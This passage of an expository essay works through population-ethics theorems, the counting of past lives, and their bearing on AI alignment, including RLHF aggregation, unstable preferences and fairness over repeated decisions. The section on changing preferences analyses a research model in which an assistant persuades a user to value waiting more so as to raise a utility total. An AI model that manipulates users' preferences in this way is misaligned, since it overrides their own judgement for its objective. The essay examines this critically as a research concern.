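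This excludes the average rule, but only because of the ban on negative critical levels. If three people live at −10, adding a fourth at −5 raises the average to −8.75, so the average rule counts adding a miserable life as an improvement. This objection is serious, but it is irrelevant to someone who expects every life to be worth living.

### Dominance for a fixed population

The 1998 theorem assumes that society maximises expected utility. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, derive this from weaker conditions. They assume a finite number of equally likely states whose probabilities everyone accepts, and begin with a fixed population of at least three people. Their two main conditions are:

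- Social statewise dominance: a prospect is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good for society in every state, and better if its outcome is also better in some state.
- Individual stochastic dominance: if each person's chance of ending up at or below any given utility is no higher under one prospect than under another, the first prospect is at least as good for society. If the chance is lower for somebody at some level, the first prospect is better.

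They add three technical conditions. Society can compare any two certain outcomes, its ranking has no sudden jumps, and some change in one person's utility can always make up for changes in everyone else's. All five conditions hold exactly when society ranks prospects by the expected value of

φ₁(u₁) + … + φₙ(uₙ)

where each φᵢ is continuous, increasing and unbounded. If society is also impartial, everyone has the same φ.

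The proof first shows that society adds up φ-values within each state. The next part is easiest to follow with two people and with φ left out. A coin toss determines the utilities of Ann and Bob:

| Step | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prospect | 3, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Give each state's total to one person | 8, 0 | 0, 6 |
| Swap Bob's heads and tails | 8, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Give the total to Ann | 14, 0 | 0, 0 |

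Moving utility between people within a state leaves that state's outcome equally good, so the prospects are equally good by statewise dominance. The swap leaves Bob with the same even chance of 6 or 0, so those prospects are also equally good by individual dominance. Society can therefore compare any two prospects by adding up utility across people and states.

Bob's swap is the contested step, because it means Ann and Bob either both do well or both do badly. Anyone who minds unequal results will object to it, as they would to Harsanyi's use of the Pareto principle.

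Individual stochastic dominance is weaker than the full Pareto principle. Suppose φ is the square root for positive utilities, and everyone can have either a certain utility of 4.5 or an even chance of 10 or 0. People who maximise expected utility on this scale all prefer the gamble, which has an expected utility of 5. Society prefers the certain 4.5, because its square root is 2.12 and the gamble's expected square root is 1.58. Gustafsson and colleagues accept this conflict with Pareto because neither option stochastically dominates the other.

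### Dominance when the population varies

For changing populations, they use a weaker condition about individuals that never compares life with non-existence. It applies only if the same people exist in each state under both prospects, and anyone who might not exist has one fixed utility wherever they exist. There must also be a single rearrangement of the states that makes everyone who is sure to exist at least as well off. Because Ann's and Bob's states must be rearranged in the same way, this condition alone doesn't require society to treat equal and unequal outcomes as equally good.

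But it does exclude the average rule. In this example, heads and tails are equally likely, and Ann exists only after heads:

| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Expected average | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Second | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1 | 3 | 5.5 |

The choice makes no difference to Ann. Bob has an even chance of utility 1 or 7 under the first prospect and of 1 or 9 under the second, so the second is better for him. The average rule still ranks the first higher, because it gives Bob's utility full weight when he is alone and half weight when Ann exists.

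The variable-population theorem combines this condition with social statewise dominance and four conditions on how society ranks riskless outcomes. Society can compare all such outcomes, including those with different numbers of people. Its ranking is anonymous, and it is continuous when the population is fixed. There is also some utility c such that if everyone lives at c, adding another person at c makes no difference. These six conditions hold exactly when society maximises the expected sum of φ(u) − φ(c) over everyone who exists. The average rule satisfies every condition except the one about individuals.

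Together, the six conditions rule out a preference for equal outcomes over equally likely unequal ones, though none does so alone. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber think this makes it harder to justify departing from the sum. An egalitarian could instead treat it as a reason to reconsider statewise dominance or the condition about individuals.

Some philosophers would reject the first condition on certain outcomes, because they think populations of different sizes may not be comparable. Gustafsson and his coauthors reply that gaps in a ranking can lead to inconsistent choices over time. They add that society then couldn't say that limiting climate change is better than letting temperatures rise a lot, since different people would exist in each case. The climate example shows that some comparisons are necessary, but one could make that comparison and still leave closer cases open.

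In McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas's *Utilitarianism with and without Expected Utility* (2017), society evaluates a prospect for a fixed population as one individual would if they had an equal chance of facing each person's prospects. If individuals maximise expected utility, society must maximise expected total utility, and this extends to changing populations. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber point out in an earlier version of their paper, *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, that the extension relies on comparing a risk of existing with not existing.

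### Whether past lives count

Suppose one person has lived at welfare level 8 and died. A planner can now choose option X, which adds one life at level 6, or option Y, which adds four lives at level 6.2.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average, counting everyone | 7.00 | 6.56 |
| Average, ignoring the dead | 6.00 | 6.20 |
| Total, counting everyone | 14.0 | 32.8 |
| Total, ignoring the dead | 6.0 | 24.8 |

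A planner who maximises the average will plan on X while the first person is alive. If the planner leaves her out of the average after her death, Y has the higher average and the planner drops the plan, although nobody has learned anything. To keep to the plan, the planner must continue to count her.

The total rule avoids this problem because Y leads by 18.8 whether or not the total includes her. A rule with a fixed critical level α also avoids it. Y then leads by 18.8 − 3α whether or not the dead are counted, so the rule chooses Y if α is below about 6.27.

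A common objection to the average rule is that lives in the distant past shouldn't affect what we do now. If a very large number of people have already lived, Y gives the higher average only if their average was below about 6.27. A couple choosing between one child and four would therefore need to know how well people lived in the Bronze Age, and an archaeological discovery could change the right choice even if the children's lives would be the same.

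A defender of the average rule has to accept that the welfare of the dead counts, since the alternative is to abandon plans. The rule doesn't treat the past as special, because it also counts living people whom the choice doesn't affect, such as those on the other side of the world. But this broadens the objection, since it is hard to see why the welfare of anyone unaffected, living or dead, should bear on how many children to have.

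One can object to this and still think that Benjamin's lost coin toss matters. His mother's choice affects him, and his lost chance bears on what he can fairly ask for, whereas the choice between X and Y makes no difference to the person who lived at 8. The exponential rule for a fixed group reflects this difference. Because it is separable, it can ignore anyone whose utility is the same under both options, but it still counts the pasts of those the choice affects.

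In *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (1995), Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert looked for principles that let history matter to some extent. One of their axioms, independence of the utilities of the dead, keeps the welfare of people whose lives are over from affecting later choices. Together with their other conditions, it leads to critical-level rules. They also showed that a rule based only on people's utilities can't give later lives less weight.

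These rules use lifetime utilities, so the pasts of living people still count. Suppose two people have each had 40 units of utility so far, and the first can expect 5 more and the second 1 more. If only future utility counted, the average would be 3, and it would rise to 5 if the second person died now. The death would also be an improvement under a rule with a critical level of 2, since the second person's future would contribute 1 − 2 = −1. With lifetime utilities, the death lowers that person's utility from 41 to 40, so it is a loss under both rules.

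Averaging within each generation and adding up the averages avoids both counting the dead and dropping the plan. X then scores 8 + 6 = 14 and Y scores 8 + 6.2 = 14.2, so Y leads by 0.2 before and after the first person's death. But this rule violates anonymity over whole histories. If the first person had lived at 6.2 and one of the later four at 8, Y would score 6.2 + 6.65 = 12.85, even though the only change is who has which utility.

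Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber's theorem also counts against averaging by period if one reads its states as periods of time. Suppose heads and tails in the Ann and Bob example are successive years, and Ann lives only in the first. Giving Bob 9 and then 1, instead of 1 and then 7, lowers the sum of the yearly averages from 8 to 6, even though Bob has more in total and Ann has the same. Someone who thinks a life should improve over time might accept that result, and Gustafsson and his coauthors acknowledge that such a person would reject the condition.

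Critical levels that depend on population size cause a milder version of the problem with the dead. Suppose the critical levels for the second, third, fourth and fifth person are 4, 5, 6 and 8. If we count the dead, the critical levels for Y's three extra lives sum to 5 + 6 + 8 = 19, which is more than the 18.8 those lives add, so X is better. If we ignore the dead, the critical levels sum to 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, so Y is better. A consistent planner would need to know how many people have ever lived, but not how well they lived.

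The total rule needs neither number, but it has a contested implication of its own. It ranks 600 billion people at a utility of 1 above 10 billion people at 50. More generally, under this rule enough lives barely worth living outweigh any number of excellent ones, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Subramanian (2023), in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics*, describes this as a well-known difficulty for classical utilitarianism and says critical levels have been proposed as a way to avoid it.

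With a critical level of 2, the 10 billion people at 50 score 480 billion and the 600 billion people at 1 score −600 billion. But adding ten people at 1 scores −10, while adding one person at −5 scores −7, so the rule ranks adding one life of suffering above adding ten lives worth living. A lower critical level makes such cases rarer, but also lets large populations with worse lives outweigh small ones with excellent lives.

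## 2023 to 2026: AI systems whose users and preferences change

To apply the theorems, a designer needs to know each person's utilities, and sometimes their prior beliefs and what they have already received. Companies that build language models usually collect much less. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human annotators choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. The company uses these choices to train a reward model, which can score any response, and then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often.

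### What pooled feedback leaves out

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research on this method. Each item of training data consists of a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. If r(y) is the score of response y, the usual model (named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry) gives the probability that an annotator prefers y to z as

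1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y)))

and the company looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This treats annotators as interchangeable and any disagreement between them as noise around one correct answer. Nothing in the data shows what an annotator gained from earlier decisions, or how well they predicted the results. A company could keep such records separately, but the usual calculation has no place for them.

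Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and the freedom to give each response any score, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the share of comparisons a response wins against randomly drawn alternatives. Training therefore does not maximise an equal-weight sum of utilities. If it did so for people with a common prior, leaving out the past would be harmless, because that rule needs no record of it.

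Suppose the research group's assistant can write short or detailed crash reports. A short report is worth 0.6 to Priya, 0.6 to Marek and 0 to Lena, and a detailed one is worth 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The detailed report has the higher total, 2 against 1.2. But if each person always picks their favourite, the short report wins two comparisons out of three and gets the higher score, because the comparisons don't measure how much more Lena cares than the others.

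Borda scores also depend on which alternatives the company includes. Suppose three of five annotators prefer the short report to the detailed one, so the short one ranks first. The company then adds a paraphrase of the detailed report that everyone finds slightly worse than the original. The short report wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others, so its Borda score is 0.6. The detailed report wins 40 per cent against the short one and 100 per cent against the paraphrase, so its score is 0.7 and it comes first, although nobody has changed their mind. A company that retrains its model on new responses can therefore reverse an earlier ranking, much as the research group reversed its plan when it recalculated everyone's utility scale after losing a grant. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but someone has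 to decide how to measure similarity.

A real reward model's scores can't all be set independently, because one set of parameters determines the scores for all prompts and responses. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that a simple model of this kind can rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the other, because the parameters that best fit the whole data set get that comparison wrong. This violates the Pareto principle, which nearly all the rules from Harsanyi onward respect in some form.

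Rules that account for inequality need even more information. If each annotator makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two responses produces the same data as one split evenly between strong and opposite preferences. Under some conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to distinguish the two populations, provided the company records which answers came from the same person.

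*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses separate estimates of each person's preferences to calculate how much each person gains from the finished model, compared with a system that chooses between two options at random. If Priya values option A at 2 more than option B, and the model picks A with probability 0.8, she gains 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6. If Lena values B at 1 more than A, she loses 0.3. Averaging over all the choices the model will face gives each person's overall gain or loss, and a designer can then limit how much anyone may lose. The method assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the options. It could supply the record of gains that an inequality-averse rule needs, although the welfare weights in the calculation stay fixed.

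### When people answer differently the second time

A company that collects feedback only once assumes that people will want the same things later. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tested this with choices about kidney transplants. Participants read descriptions of two hypothetical patients and decided who should get the only available kidney. The descriptions had eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list.

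Participants completed up to five sessions over up to two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each session. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three sessions.

On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. Answers were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less stable when the choice involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session. Agreement between the models fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

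This instability made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. In three of the four tests, a network trained on one session also became less accurate over time for the least stable group.

These numbers don't show whether anyone's values changed. Suppose someone attends all five sessions, so sees a repeated comparison ten times, and chooses patient A eight times and patient B twice. The stability score is 0.8 whether the two choices of B are scattered, which would look like mistakes, or both come in the last session, which may mean the person changed their mind. Even a late switch is ambiguous. Many participants relied on fewer features as the study went on, and Keswani and colleagues point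 out that they may have been tired or may have worked out what they cared about. They conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

Comparing answers within a session would help a little to distinguish noise from changed values, since few people change their values while answering 60 questions. If someone is as inconsistent within sessions as between them, noise is the simpler explanation. Keswani and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants were laypeople facing hypothetical cases, and that two weeks is a short time for values to change.

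The distinction matters for dynamic consistency because the theorems assume that each person's utility function stays fixed and only the evidence changes. Suppose the group has promised Marek the second night and he then says he would rather have storage. If he means it, keeping the plan gives him something he no longer wants, but if he was tired when he said it, dropping the plan does the harm that dynamic consistency was meant to prevent. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, some mixture or neither, and think the answer depends on why the preference changed.

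### When the system changes what people want

Sometimes the AI system itself changes its users' preferences. Micah Carroll and four co-authors studied this problem in a 2024 machine learning conference paper, "AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions". Suppose an assistant allocates a night on a shared machine, which is worth 1 to either Priya or Marek, while waiting is worth 0. The assistant gives the night to Priya and persuades Marek that waiting is nearly as good, so that he now values it at 0.8. The total is 1.8 by his new utilities and 1 by his old ones. An assistant that maximises the total of the utilities people have afterwards will therefore persuade him whenever it can. The Pareto principle doesn't determine which utilities the designer should use, because it requires each person to have one ranking of the options.

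Even fairly old AI systems can influence people. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite a 2023 experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on a policy issue. Influence can also leave people better informed. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, an effect that lasted at least two months.

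Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind model a subtler effect, in which an assistant pulls people back towards their past values. A simplified version, with one dimension and no influence from friends, has three numbers. V is what the user currently values, M is the assistant's estimate of V, and E is the set of values that best suits current social conditions. At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V. V moves a fraction w of the way towards E through the user's experience, and a fraction α of the way towards M through their use of the assistant.

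Now let E move by a small amount v at every step. In the long run, V and M move at the same speed, and one can solve for the gaps between them. M keeps up only if it is v/λ behind V. The assistant therefore pulls the user back by αv/λ at each step, and experience has to make up for that as well as for the movement of E. The user's distance from E settles at

(v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, a user without an assistant is 0.1 behind. An assistant with α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1 increases the gap to 0.4. If the assistant updates its estimate faster, with λ = 0.6, the gap is 0.15.

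Tomašev and colleagues call the danger value lock-in, and conclude that assistants should adapt over time instead of applying a fixed amount of influence. In their model, people use an assistant more when its estimate is close to their current values, so the estimate and the values can both fall behind the times without the user noticing. However, the argument depends on the model's assumption that some values suit the times best and that people do better by holding them. Tomašev and colleagues say they aren't making an ethical claim, and note that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. But in the model, someone who rejects the new norms for good reasons would still count as lagging behind.

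The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed that someone whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. This resembles treating the self in each period as a separate person, and both approaches need a justification for the weights. If an AI assistant can influence the person's future values, it can also influence the combination.

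In their workshop paper *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that some influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and that designers should control where it leads. They distinguish momentary wants from practical goals, long-term commitments and general values, which can conflict. They want changes in preferences to be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the people themselves on reflection. These conditions seem sensible for one person, though the last is hard to check if the person reflects with the assistant that influenced them.

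Having several stakeholders also creates a fairness problem. If Marek is easier to persuade than Priya, he will end up asking for less, and an equal-weight sum will give him less. This rule still passes every test of anonymity, because those tests depend only on people's current utilities, not on how people came to have them.

### Equal treatment of people with unequal stakes

In May 2026, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, questioned whether anonymity is the right demand for AI systems at all. They treat a system as a function

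Y = f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ)

where X is the user's request, Y is the system's output and P₁ to Pₙ are the preferences that stakeholders have stated. Anonymity means that it makes no difference which stakeholder stated which preference. Bachmann and colleagues raise two objections. The system may affect some people much more than others, and those people may deserve more consideration. And a system that ignores all the stated preferences is perfectly anonymous, since it treats everyone equally badly.

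Their own example, a chatbot that helps school students choose a university course, shows why the first objection matters. The stakeholders are the education authorities, the parents' associations and eight educational institutions, each of which wants the chatbot to promote its own agenda. If the system gives all ten stated preferences equal weight, the institutions have 80 per cent of the influence. The students have the most at stake, but they aren't counted as stakeholders and only type the requests.

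But this objection applies to counting stated preferences equally, while anonymity in the theorems applies to utilities. Suppose one option is worth 10 to a student, and the opposite option is worth 1 to each of two universities. If utilities are on a common scale and weighted equally, the student wins by 10 to 2. This rule is anonymous because the result would be the same whoever had 10 at stake. The student would lose 2 to 1 in a vote, or if each party's utilities were rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over these two options before being added. So designers can treat people equally and still respond to unequal stakes, if they can measure the stakes. Most AI systems have no such measurements, so the objection is serious for them.

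The second objection shows that anonymity is not enough on its own. A rule that is indifferent between all options is anonymous, dynamically consistent and independent of history, and only the Pareto principle excludes it. As a first step, Bachmann and colleagues suggest a condition called participation, under which stating your preferences must never lead to an output you like less. A chatbot that ignores everyone also meets this condition, because stating preferences never changes its output. They also suggest a more useful test, which compares the system's output with what it would have produced without any stated preferences. The system fails if everyone prefers the output produced without them.

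One also has to decide what to equalise across people. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses households that sell solar power to a grid with limited capacity. Suppose one household can supply 10 kilowatts, another can supply 2 and the grid can take only 8, so the operator has to turn away 4. Minimising the largest cut takes 2 from each household, which leaves the small one with no sales. Maximising the sum of the logarithms of what each household sells takes all 4 from the large one, so they sell 6 and 2. Both rules are anonymous, but the first applies anonymity to losses and the second to sales.

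Hall and colleagues consider anonymity natural when people have equal standing, but think it may be inappropriate when some have priority by prior agreement. A hospital might have such priority for electricity. A designer could then require anonymity only among those with the same priority, but would need to defend the choice of priority levels separately.

### Rules for decisions that repeat

Bachmann and colleagues think a chatbot that recommends courses is unfair if it repeatedly leaves out a university whose courses are suitable. Nobody could reasonably object to a single omission, since no list can include every university, so one has to look at a sequence of answers to see the unfairness.

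Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, worked out how to score the fairness of a whole sequence of decisions. In their opening example, two countries each receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months. Under one plan, country A gets 20,000 a month for two months, then country B gets the same for the next two. Under the other, both get 10,000 every month. A score based only on final totals gives both plans the same result, but scoring fairness each month distinguishes them. If the monthly score is what the worse-off country has received so far, in units of 10,000 doses, the first plan scores 0, 0, 2 and 4, a total of 6, while the second scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, a total of 10.

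In this framework, a designer chooses how to measure each person's situation, when to measure it and how to combine the results into a score. A system that has data only on the present can't calculate the combined score, so it needs a memory, such as a running count of the doses each country has received. Ordinary planning methods work once that count is part of the description of the present. The system then satisfies anonymity over whole histories if swapping names doesn't change the score. It can also keep to its plans if it always scores the complete sequence.

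The contents of the memory affect who gets the next turn. After Priya's first run crashes, she and Marek are level if the research group's system counts finished runs, but Marek is behind if it counts turns on the machine. Counting turns is a rough way to record that Priya has had her chance. Hayashi's exponential rule does this more exactly by lowering her weight.

Complete records become a burden over time. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, point out that running totals keep growing, so a system that learns by trial and error keeps meeting situations it has never seen. Suppose each step is worth at most 1 and the system rounds totals to the nearest tenth. After 1,000 steps it has to distinguish about 10,000 possible totals per person, or about a trillion combinations for three people. Kumar and Yeoh instead multiply the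 old total by a factor γ below 1 before adding each new gain:

new total = γ × old total + latest gain

The total then cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the limit is 10, which gives about 100 values per person and a million combinations. They report that their learning system found fair policies with this method but failed with complete records as the number of steps increased.

They also think that complete records can lead the system to compensate too much. In their example, Alice uses a resource alone for ten steps and then Bob joins. Suppose each step is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and the system always tries to raise the lower total. With complete records, Bob gets the next ten steps. With γ = 0.9, Alice's total has shrunk to 6.5 when he arrives, and Bob gets only five steps before it is her turn again.

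Discounting the past can make decisions inconsistent over time. If a group planned for equal totals when Bob arrived, it would have promised him ten steps. If it then switched to discounted totals, it would break that promise after five. Discounting also rewards people who take their turns early, because old gains count for less in later decisions. Kumar and Yeoh defend the method partly by saying that people forgive and forget, but this describes how people judge fairness and doesn't show that they are right to judge it that way. Alice's complaint also seems to have little to do with how old her gains are. She used the resource when nobody else wanted it, so the system could start both totals at zero when Bob arrives.

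Another approach tries to build fairness into a fixed rule, without keeping a record. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, consider systems that rank items by adding up their features with fixed weights, as a hospital might rank patients. People disagree about the weights, but the system needs one set for all its decisions. Baharav and colleagues want each group to agree with the system's ranking of pairs of items at least in proportion to its size, so a group with 40 per cent of the population should agree on at least 40 per cent of pairs.

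One can picture each set of weights as an arrow. If the items are spread evenly in all directions, two arrows at an angle of d degrees rank a share 1 − d/180 of pairs the same way. Suppose 60 per cent of people have one arrow and 40 per cent have another, 170 degrees away. The usual method averages the weights. Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which minimises the average squared angle to everyone's arrow:

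| Method | Angle from the larger group | Larger group agrees on | Smaller group agrees on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weights | 19° | 90% of pairs | 16% of pairs |
| Angular mean | 68° | 62% of pairs | 43% of pairs |

They prove that under the angular mean, a group with population share s is never more than (1 − s) × 180 degrees from the system's arrow, so the system agrees with the group on at least a share s of items on average. This guarantee holds only in the long run and requires items to be spread evenly in all directions. No fixed rule of this type can ensure proportional agreement within each batch of items, although the shortfall shrinks as batches get larger.

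Baharav and colleagues tested the method on three data sets of preferences about self-driving cars, food donations and kidneys. People's weights were so similar that every method easily met the standard. The researchers then kept only the two features people disagreed about most. In the kidney data, averaging the weights gave the worst-served person 0.3 times their proportional share, while the angular mean gave 3.3 times.

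The guarantee protects large groups but means very little for someone with unusual views, because one person's share among 404 people is only a quarter of 1 per cent. The worst-served person therefore agreed with the angular mean on about 0.8 per cent of pairs, far fewer than if the system had ranked the patients at random. Under a more flexible rule in the same test, which reduces people's weight within each batch as they get their way, the worst-served person agreed on about 19 per cent of pairs.

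The angular mean's weights stay the same, so it never drops a plan because of what has already happened. But it measures only how often people get their way, not how much each decision matters to them. A group could win all the trivial comparisons, lose all the important ones and still have its full share.

### Someone who joins late

Most of these rules assume a fixed list of people, but users constantly join and leave AI systems, so someone has to decide how much weight a newcomer gets. The following example doesn't come from the literature.

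When the new driver worked, Priya's and Marek's weights moved from equal to 0.75 and 0.25, because Priya had given the driver a 0.9 probability of working and Marek had given it 0.3. Noor then joined the group. Before the driver was tested, she would have given it a 0.3 probability of working.

The group could admit her as an equal, with a third of the total weight, and let Priya and Marek divide the rest in their current ratio of 3 to 1. Or it could treat her as if she had been there from the start. The three weights are then proportional to 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 1.5:

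| Method | Priya | Marek | Noor | What the group needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit Noor as an equal | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | The current weights and the number of members |
| Treat Noor as present from the start | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | What all three believed before the test |

The choice affects who gets the machine. If tonight's run is worth 1 to Priya and 2 to Noor, Noor gets the machine when the group treats her as an equal, with a score of 0.67 to Priya's 0.50. If the group instead treats Noor as present from the start, Priya gets it, with a score of 0.60 to Noor's 0.40.

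The second method needs more information than the group may have kept. The group would also have reached weights of 0.75 and 0.25 if Priya had given the driver a probability of 0.3 and Marek 0.1, but Noor's weight would then be 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The current weights are enough to choose between Priya and Marek, but not to compare their past predictions with a newcomer's.

The group also has to find out what Noor would have believed before a test whose result she may already know. If she claims she was certain the driver would work, her weight rises to 1/2.2, or about 0.45. The founders can check what Priya and Marek said at the time, but nothing Noor says now can prove what she would have said then.

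Admitting Noor as an equal avoids these questions and is easier to justify to her, since she never agreed to bet her influence on the driver. Priya might object that Noor has a third of the weight without having risked anything, while Marek, who held the same belief, has only a sixth. Both methods uphold Priya and Marek's bet by keeping the ratio between their weights at 3 to 1, whereas setting all three weights to a third would undo it. A group that expects newcomers could avoid arguing about this later by including an admission rule in its original plan.

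### Different priors or different information

Whether Noor's 0.3 should count against her also depends on why she would have believed it. People may disagree because they have different priors or have seen different evidence.

Suppose a sound machine finishes 90 per cent of its runs and a faulty one finishes 30 per cent. Priya and Marek both start with a probability of 0.5 that the machine is sound. Priya then sees a run finish, which raises her probability to 0.75, and Marek sees a different run crash, which lowers his to 0.125. If they tell each other what they saw, they have the same evidence. A sound machine produces these two results with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a faulty one with a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Priya and Marek therefore both now give a probability of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.21) = 0.3 that the machine is sound.

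If they had started at 0.8 and 0.2, the same exchange would have left them at about 0.63 and 0.10. More runs would bring them closer but wouldn't make them agree exactly. Sharing evidence is certain to remove a disagreement only if people started with the same prior, agree on how likely each result would be if the machine were sound or faulty, and honestly report everything they saw.

A system that mistakes different information for different priors will shift weights for no good reason. Suppose Priya and Marek start at 0.5 and don't talk. She gives the next run a 0.75 probability of finishing, and he gives it 0.375. If it finishes, the system gives her twice his weight, so she gains influence over all later decisions just because she happened to see the run that finished. Had they talked first, both would have given the next run a probability of 0.48, and their weights would have stayed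 equal.

Pairwise feedback makes this mistake hard to detect. When an annotator rejects an answer, the company doesn't learn whether they dislike its recommendation or think it gets a fact wrong, nor what evidence they have. To find out, it could show annotators the same evidence and ask again. This would resolve disagreements about information, but any that remain may come from priors or values, and the company would have to ask annotators directly for their probabilities to tell which.

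Asking the same question could settle Noor's case. Suppose Priya, Marek and Noor would all have started at 0.3, and Priya reached 0.9 only because she had read a report of the driver working on a similar machine. If she had shared the report and the others had interpreted it the same way, all three would have given the driver a probability of 0.9. Priya and Marek would then have kept equal weights after the test, and Noor would get a third of the weight under either method.
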